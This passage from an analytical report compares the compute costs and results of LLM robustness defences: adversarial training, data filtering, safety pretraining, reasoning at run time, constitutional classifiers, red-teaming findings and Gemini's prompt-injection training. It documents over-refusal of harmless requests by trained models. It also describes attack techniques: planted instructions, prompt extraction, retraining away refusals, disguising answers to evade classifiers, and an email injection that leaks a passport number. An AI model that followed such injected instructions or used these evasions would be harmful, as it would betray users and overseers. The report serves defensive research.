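On Zephyr, attacks succeeded on a fifth as many requests after the $11 method as after the $192 method. Spending more within one method also helped. Adding gradient-search examples halved the remaining failures, at about seven times the price. This evidence suggests that developers should choose a method before deciding how much to spend on it.

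Attacks also need to be updated as the model trains, so preparing them in advance is a poor substitute for searching during training. *MixAT* reports that when all the attacked examples were prepared in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded roughly doubled for both Zephyr and Llama 3.

All of these tests use fixed attack budgets of a few hundred steps, so they do not show whether the methods that use less compute improve the slope between attacker and defender compute that Howe and colleagues measured.

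### Refusals of harmless requests and lost capability

The fourth column of the table comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that tests for needless refusals. After the paraphrase training, Llama 3 failed to answer 60% of them, up from 2%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, since the same model answered 85% of a simpler set of 40 harmless requests. The model trained with R2D2 answered only 30% of that simpler set.

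Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model trained with R2D2 refused so much because its training requests were mostly blunt commands, which taught it to refuse blunt phrasing as well as harmful content. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer some harmful requests, so a model that refuses too much can still be easy to break.

Standard tests often miss this damage. Many leave out the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and without it the model may behave as if it were not in a conversation. Paraphrase training lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but the model's conversation score fell by 23 points.

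*MixAT* reports that latent adversarial training was hard to balance on Zephyr. One setting preserved the model's helpfulness, but attacks still succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. Another reduced that to 52.5%, but the MMLU score dropped from 56% to 23%, about what random guessing would give. The paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the better results of the published Llama 3 version, so the method may need a lot of tuning that isn't counted in its training compute.

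Developers can partly adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness without retraining. The paraphrase method stores what the model learned as a separate addition to its parameters, which developers can multiply by any number. On Zephyr, multipliers between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while multipliers above 1 caused many more refusals.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

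A chatbot that never learned how to make a weapon has less to reveal when a jailbreak works. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats. They filtered the data in up to two stages:

1. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
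2. A small classifier read the others and removed those it judged to be about dangerous biology. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed everything that the first had caught.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. In the harder format, where the model could not compare the possible answers, filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 26.8%, close to what guessing would score. The average score on general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, though the strictest filter lowered that average by half a point.

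*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and tests this by filtering out medical content. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on the filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much training compute to match an unfiltered model on medical text. The effect grew with scale.

Filtering removes knowledge, but a model can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, largely stopped this. The researchers also tried to go further by teaching the models false biology, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the test.

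### Why a choice of data can cost so little

A training run costs the same whether a token comes from a cookery blog or a virology paper. O'Brien and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so their only additional compute went to choosing the data. Suppose a classifier with *n* parameters reads a fraction *q* of the *D* training tokens once, and the model has *N* parameters. With 2 operations per parameter per token for reading and 6 for training, the classifier's compute as a share of the training run is

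$$\frac{2nqD}{6ND} = \frac{nq}{3N}$$

A classifier that is a twentieth of the model's size and reads a twelfth of the training text would add about 0.14% to training compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, two-stage filtering of all the data added 0.83% to the FLOP of the training run, and the version that led to the 26.8% score added 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% came from running a much larger language model to help build the filter, which a developer needs to do only once. The whole filter would add about 0.08% if the model were ten times as large and the data stayed the same.

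The overhead was probably larger when measured in money. The filtering run occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one of the models would take about 35,000 GPU-hours if the chips ran at 25% of their peak speed, so filtering used about 8% as much chip time as training. The keyword search ran on ordinary processors, so a better-organised pipeline might not have left so many expensive chips idle.

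The effect can be large because a few documents hold most of the specialised knowledge on a subject. A model picks up grammar from almost any text, but it can learn an obscure laboratory fact only from the texts that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect, however, that a model can develop behaviour such as insulting someone or assisting with a crime without learning it from any particular document. This would explain why filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out biology text.

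### Adding safety data to pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that removing harmful text from the pretraining data could even make a model less robust. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text, gave them ordinary safety fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned them again on school mathematics. After the safety fine-tuning, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the model with ordinary pretraining complied with 38.8% of them, while the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%.

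Adding safety lessons to the pretraining data worked better. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages with explanations of the dangers, which reduced the rate to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays on why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful text during pretraining. The rate fell to 8.4% with an answering method that drops drafts likely to lead to the tag. Teaching the tag only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

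Most of these figures measure how well safety training survives later changes to the model, which is easier than withstanding a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered model from the same project and found that it did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than an unfiltered one. Prompts containing several harmful examples could still break it.

Preparing the data also took substantial compute. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, so the rewriting took about a quarter of the 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the pretraining data for harmfulness. If it read all 600 billion tokens, scoring took more compute than training. For a model a hundred times as large trained on the same text, scoring and rewriting together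 would add less than 2% to the training compute, and Maini and colleagues have published their datasets for others to reuse.

The side effects were small. General test scores were about the same as with ordinary data. In a test of 300 harmless requests, the models refused no more often, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in such refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents to the pretraining mix to improve a model's alignment, also reports only a marginal loss of capability.

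### When to introduce the safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept every run at 600 billion tokens and changed only when the safety lessons began. Some models trained on the mixture with safety lessons from the start. Others trained on safe text first and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of the run, or never switched. Once the data exists, every schedule takes the same training compute.

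With ordinary answering, switching after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, and never switching gave the least safe ones before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best. Models that switched at 0% saw the most safety data but were not the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it understands language.

The best schedule depended on how the model answered and what it faced. Starting immediately worked best with the warning tags in most tests, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what they meant. Against the gradient search, timing made no clear difference with ordinary answering, but with the tags, models trained on the 20% and 60% schedules were much more robust. Average scores on general tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that started immediately scored highest. The same schedules may not suit a model hundreds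 of times as large.

### Models that anyone can retrain

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it until it stops refusing and run it without any safeguard classifiers, so an attacker does not need to find a clever prompt. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including the five with special defences such as latent adversarial training and TAR, which rehearses tampering during training. Evidently, a model that is robust to prompts may not be robust to retraining.

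Earlier papers often reported that such defences survived thousands of fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lasted longer. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology that the filter had targeted, and the models still resisted relearning it. At the same batch size, 300 steps would be about 10 million tokens. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not have this effect on filtered models.

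| | Retraining withstood | Attacker's chip time | Developer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | several hundred steps, about 10 million tokens | about 1 GPU-hour | varies by method |
| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | 34 GPU-hours | 0.61% to 0.83% of training FLOP |

The attacker's times in the table assume the model size and batch size in *Deep Ignorance*. Even the longer attack costs $70 to $170 at $2 to $5 per GPU-hour, and uses about 1% as much chip time as the filtering run. An attacker who succeeds can also publish the altered model for others to use.

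This attacker may be limited by data rather than compute. The biology texts and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their creators over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering helps most if the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. An attacker who already has the right documents can put them in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with such documents. The 10,000-step result also comes from the people who built the filter, and outside tests have overturned such results before.

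### Methods compared

The percentages below come from different models and tests, so they show each method's effect but can't be used to rank all the methods. In the first three rows, the model counts as failing on a harmful request if any of the attacks works.

| Method | Extra compute | Gain | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on text (R2D2) | $192 for a 7B model | Requests broken: 100% to 77.5% | Direct requests and six jailbreak methods |
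| Adversarial training on embeddings | $20 for a 7B model | Requests broken: 100% to 67.5% | Direct requests and six jailbreak methods |
| Paraphrases and embeddings | $11 for a 7B model | Requests broken: 100% to 15% | Direct requests and six jailbreak methods |
| Refusal training with attacks on embeddings and inner layers | 9 times plain refusal training | Attack success: 19.7% to 0.9% | Gradient search |
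| Filtering out dangerous biology | 0.61% of training FLOP | Test score: 36.3% to 26.8%; resisted relearning | Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology |
| Safety lessons in pretraining | At least a quarter of training FLOP for a 1.7B model; under 2% for one 100 times as large | Harmful compliance: 38.8% to 20.0%, or 8.4% with warning tags | Harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics |
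| Starting those lessons after 20% of pretraining | None | Safest of four schedules with ordinary answering | Harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics |

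## Experiments on spending compute at run time instead

A developer can also leave a trained model unchanged and use more compute each time it answers, by letting it reason for longer or having another model check the conversation. This run-time compute competes with training, because much of the hardware that serves customers could train models instead.

A robustness share of training compute leaves out all compute used for defence at run time. The invented company in the first section used 2 of its 2,000 units of compute to make its main model robust and nearly 1,000 to serve customers. Classifiers that added 5% to the compute for every answer would use almost 50 units a year, about 25 times as much as the robustness training, but the company's robustness share would still be 1.7%. If the company then dropped the robustness training, the share would fall to zero, even though it would be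 using far more compute on defence than it did before adding the classifiers.

### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and every extra token takes another pass through the network. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They varied how much reasoning they asked for and, in most tests, the attacker's resources. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and didn't tell the models anything about the attacks.

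The simplest tasks were mathematics problems. Each prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked block of text, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by 7. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

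More examples made the first attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. With the multiply-by-7 attack, the success rate rose at first and then fell. This attack failed when the model did very little reasoning, probably because the model didn't have enough compute to follow the attacker's instructions.

The pattern was similar when the model had to answer a question from a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attacker's success rate fell to zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also generally improved accuracy on manipulated images.

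Zaremba and colleagues see run-time compute as having an advantage over adversarial training, which requires the developer to guess what attacks people will use. A model that has been given a rule can use extra reasoning to apply it to an input unlike any it was trained on. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so a customer who pays for it to solve a hard problem may get some robustness at no extra cost. As with training that serves two purposes, it is hard to say how much of this compute counts as defence.

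### Where longer reasoning did not help

Longer reasoning made little difference when the attacker was a language model that rewrote harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing signs of bad intent and asking for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the automated grader, which counted some answers as failures even though they may not have broken OpenAI's rules. That is plausible, but it means the clearest gains came from tasks with one correct answer. Many requests that worry developers are ambiguous, and more reasoning can't settle whether a model should answer them when the rules are unclear.

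The results were better against human attackers. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules on sexual content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. The researchers then tested the prompts that succeeded at each level on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
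| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, which is a useful gain, but their success rate was still far from zero. The levels are settings rather than FLOP counts, so the table does not give an exchange rate like the one Howe and colleagues measured for adversarial training.

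Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A prompt designed to make models reason less worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can be a bad sign too. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the typical case, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker who could cause such loops would both weaken the defence and increase the developer's bill.

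### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, asked whether the gains depend on hiding it. They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and controlled the length of the reasoning directly. A program made a model answer immediately if it reached its limit, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it was about to stop early.

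When the researchers judged only the final answers, they found much the same pattern as OpenAI. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, a model called QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also went from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt to resisting about 80%. Longer reasoning again made little difference on harmful requests.

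The trend reversed when they judged the reasoning instead. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept planted instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens but less than 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to leaking secrets fell by roughly 60 points. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues offer a simple explanation. If every token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that *L* tokens reveal something is at least

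$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With a *p* of 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice the risk varies from token to token, but longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it shouldn't.

How much harm a model's visible reasoning can do depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is leaked as soon as it appears there, and dangerous instructions in the reasoning are useful to the attacker even if the final answer is a refusal. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually needs to change the final answer, so a mention of those instructions in the reasoning does little harm by itself.

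That changes when a model can use tools while it reasons, because it can then act before it reaches a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call outside software from within their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided an unsafe call in 100% of cases when the limit was 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when it was 8,000. The models couldn't actually use tools, so this shows a possible danger but doesn't measure the risk in commercial agents. Hiding the reasoning would not prevent such calls, and it may not keep the reasoning secret. Contestants in a red-teaming competition exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

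*Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that run-time compute helps most when a model is already robust. To explain this, it hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. On this account, adversarial training makes more attacked inputs resemble that data. Weakening the attack has a similar effect, so less robust models also benefit from more reasoning when attacks are weaker. If this is right, training and run-time compute are partly complements, and a developer who cuts one may get less from the other.

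### Training a model to reason about its rules

Longer reasoning is more useful if the model knows what rules to apply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company teaches its rules to its o-series, the family that includes o1:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and answers.
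3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the results, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with another model that can see the rules scoring the answers.

Deliberative alignment does not require people to write any of the training answers. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The adversarial training described earlier often made needless refusals more common. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, cautions that the test used jailbreaks designed for models that do not reason about rules, so attackers may find new ones. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model and tries to reduce it at run time.

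The fine-tuning can take very little compute. *STAR-1* (2025) adapted the idea for open reasoning models. It started with 41,000 requests matched to written policies and ended with about 1,000 training examples. If each example had 2,000 tokens, training on them five times would use 10 million tokens, a millionth of the number in a 10-trillion-token pretraining run. The reinforcement learning takes more compute. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method at OpenAI, call that stage "high-compute", but the company's announcement doesn't give a figure in FLOP or GPU-hours.

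The model also has to write its reasoning every time it answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot and found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 607 of output. When they had a language model reason about whether an input or an output was harmful, it wrote around 240 tokens. If a model wrote that much about its rules before every answer, its output would grow by roughly 40%, but the total number of tokens it read and wrote by only 1.2%. Writing a token generally costs more than reading one, so the percentage increase in cost would fall between those two figures.

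### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues mainly aimed to put the checking in separate models. They began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it might permit high-school chemistry and forbid purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then made more examples from these by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and used another program to generate new attacks.

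The researchers fine-tuned two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, while the output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer and can stop the answer partway through. They chose separate classifiers partly because their early attempts to train the chatbot itself on successful attacks had not generalised well, for instance from text to code.

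The classifiers' two best-known results come from different versions. Human red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The researchers used automated attacks to test a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%, increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

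The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token, not a measurement of FLOP. It also depends on how people use the chatbot. About 97% of the tokens the classifiers read in the sample were input, so most of the overhead came from checking long prompts.

### The cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the first system. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. An "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together is harder to fool, but it took 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers.

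The researchers then saved compute by checking in two stages. A classifier a third of the size checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the full-sized one. If running the full-sized classifier on one exchange uses 1 unit of compute, the first stage uses 0.33 units per exchange and the second averages 0.1, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. To reduce that share, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a harmfulness score from activations the chatbot already computes. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the decision combines both scores.

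In this table, a vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The second column is based on the assumption that the first system added 23.7%.

| System | Approximate addition to serving cost | Vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 24% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
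| Exchange classifier | 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 7% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the final overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would probably be higher for a smaller chatbot, because the same classifier would be larger relative to the model. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, based on comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the older type of system.

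The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first one, and queries were independent, red teamers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and the questions and rewards for red teamers changed over time. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

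### How much use makes the costs equal

Suppose that a training measure adds 1% to the compute of a training run, once, and a classifier adds 5% to the compute of every answer. If *C* is the compute for the training run and *V* is the compute for serving the model without the classifier, the two measures cost the same when

$$0.01\,C = 0.05\,V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = 0.2\,C$$

The classifier overtakes the other measure in total compute once serving has used a fifth as much compute as training. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and serving takes 2, so this happens after the model has processed 0.6 times as many tokens as it trained on. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that is 18 trillion, or about 900 million exchanges of the average length in Anthropic's sample. If the training run used 10^26 FLOP and cost $225 million, as in the earlier example, each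 measure would have cost $2.25 million by then.

A popular model could reach the break-even point quickly. Suppose a company, like OpenAI in the estimates given earlier, splits its compute about evenly between R&D and serving and uses about 10% of the R&D half for final training runs. A year of serving would then use about ten times as much compute as those runs. If one model accounted for all the serving and all the final training runs, it would break even in about a week.

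| Run-time measure | Added to each answer | Serving compute at break-even, relative to training | Tokens served | Time at that company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that triples the compute per answer | 200% | 0.5% | 0.45 trillion | 4 hours |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | 4.2% | 3.8 trillion | 1.5 days |
| The classifier in the example | 5% | 20% | 18 trillion | 1 week |
| Anthropic's 2026 system | 1% | 100% | 90 trillion | 5 weeks |

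Over the life of a widely used model, even a 1% overhead at run time uses more compute than a one-time 1% addition to training. If few people use the model, the classifier could use less compute than the extra training. This comparison leaves out the compute for training the classifier, though a developer may be able to reuse the same classifier with several chatbots.

Run-time defenses and robustness training can differ in how well they protect a model even when they use the same amount of compute. Developers can update a classifier when they discover a new attack, without retraining the chatbot, and they can use longer reasoning only for risky requests. A training measure has to be repeated for each new model, and the adversarial training in earlier experiments often failed against unfamiliar attacks. No study described here has compared the two approaches with the same compute budget and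 the same attackers, so the break-even point shows when they use equal compute but not which protects better.

### What a download removes

Most run-time protections work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the probe, the classifiers or any monitoring like OpenAI's. They can also read all of the model's reasoning and cut it short, which removes the benefit of thinking for longer.

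A downloaded model keeps the protections trained into its parameters. These include the effects of adversarial training, filtered pretraining data and deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about rules. An attacker can still weaken these protections by retraining the model, as described earlier.

Access to the parameters also makes stronger attacks possible. Zaremba and colleagues let an attacker optimise the input embeddings of o1 models, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Longer reasoning helped against nearly all of these attacks when their strength was limited, but when the attacker could set enough embeddings without restriction, the attacks' success rate quickly approached 100%.

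The share of training compute spent on robustness is therefore more informative for a company that releases its model's parameters, because nearly all the protection it can provide has to come from training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could spend almost no training compute on robustness and still have classifiers check every message.

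## Evidence from red teaming real systems

Anyone attacking a commercial chatbot has to get past the trained model, any classifiers and the company's account bans. Red teams test this whole system, and they usually measure attack effort in hours of expert work, number of attempts or dollars rather than FLOP. Their results are the best evidence of how hard real products are to break, but they rarely show how much of that difficulty comes from training compute.

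### How red teaming works

Human red teamers start with a list of requests that a system should refuse and look for ways to get answers anyway. They value universal jailbreaks most, because an attacker can reuse one method on many requests. Developers can speed up the search by showing trusted testers things that ordinary users can't see. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI let outside testers read the reasoning of its monitoring model and see how its classifiers labelled each message.

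Automated red teaming uses a program to search for attacks. In one method that OpenAI describes, a language model lists things an attacker might want, and a second model is trained with reinforcement learning to get them from the target model. OpenAI also designed the method to produce varied attacks, since a program that finds one successful attack may keep repeating it.

Public contests and bounty programmes pay people for attacks that work. They attract many more participants than a company could hire, but nobody knows how many hours each person spends. Gray Swan, which runs such contests, reuses the attacks to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 19 contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

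A developer can pair a successful attack with a correct response and add both to the training data. It can also train a classifier to recognise the attack, change the model's written instructions, or ban accounts that use it.

Outside testers can't make a developer fix the flaws they find. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, and its head, Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will. A shared severity scale might settle some of these disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (reported by Ferreira, 2026, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

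### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested from leading AI companies. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

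The multiple is very uncertain because it comes from one test of each system. If a tester has the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of such comparisons. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to more than 1,000.

An organised group could also easily afford seven hours of work, which would cost a little over $1,000 at $150 an hour. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the improvement is probably most effective against people without expertise.

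#### Differences between harms and developers

Safeguards can be strong against one kind of misuse and weak against another. In a talk on the same work, the Institute's red-team lead said it took five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content (Davies 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*). Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

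The Institute gives two reasons why models are better protected against some harms than others. Some monitoring models detect only one type of request, and a developer can block a subject more strictly when few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it. A company can therefore raise its best result by concentrating on one subject, and a single robustness figure would not show how little protection there is on other subjects.

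Robustness also varies between developers. Some recent systems fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. The Institute measured models' resistance to attacks from a public contest and compared it with their capability, as measured by GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This agrees with the controlled experiments, in which larger models were not reliably harder to attack.

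The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. That is probably right, and it is the red teaming finding most relevant to spending. But the Institute doesn't publish what any company spent, so readers can't tell whether the better systems took twice or a hundred times as many resources as the weaker ones.

#### Results from 2026

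Later tests focused on hacking. In spring 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

The Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety testing, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the Institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

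| System | Misuse tested | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two unnamed systems (2024–2025) | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Newer of the two, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (summer 2026) | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round |

The table shows that skilled people who keep trying still find failures, even in systems whose developers have invested heavily in defence. It doesn't show that progress stopped after 2025, because the later tests covered a different kind of misuse and the testers of GPT-5.6 had privileged access.

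These failures can be expensive for a company. Kahn (2026) reported in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as those that had led the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model.

### Google's adversarial training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed published accounts of adversarial training in a commercial model. It studies prompt injections in material that Gemini reads for a user. For example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger.

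The researchers built programs that searched for such instructions automatically. The programs used invented conversations for the search, and the researchers then tested the best result on new ones. A high success rate therefore means that an attacker could send the same message to many people without knowing anything about them. Creating a message that was very successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

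To train Gemini 2.5, they prepared examples in three steps:

1. Write many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and handles private information.
2. Use the automated attacks to find thousands of hidden instructions that work, and insert them into the conversations.
3. Generate responses that do what the user asked and ignore the hidden instructions, and keep only those that pass a check by another model.

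They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks that misused email but none that misused the calendar, so the calendar tests show whether the training also helped against attacks that misuse a different tool.

The results below come from three search methods. TAP uses a language model to write many versions of a message, then develops the most promising ones. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes wording and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make the target model more likely to obey.

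| Tool and attack | Success, Gemini 2.0 | Success, Gemini 2.5 | Practice queries, 2.0 | Practice queries, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
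| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | none succeeded |

Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell by about 47%, from 89.4% to 42.1%. The 47% is a difference in percentage points. The average overstates the protection, because a real attacker can choose the best method. Against the calendar tool, the best attack still worked 94.6% of the time. It took only half as many practice queries as on the older model, so the training did not make the search longer.

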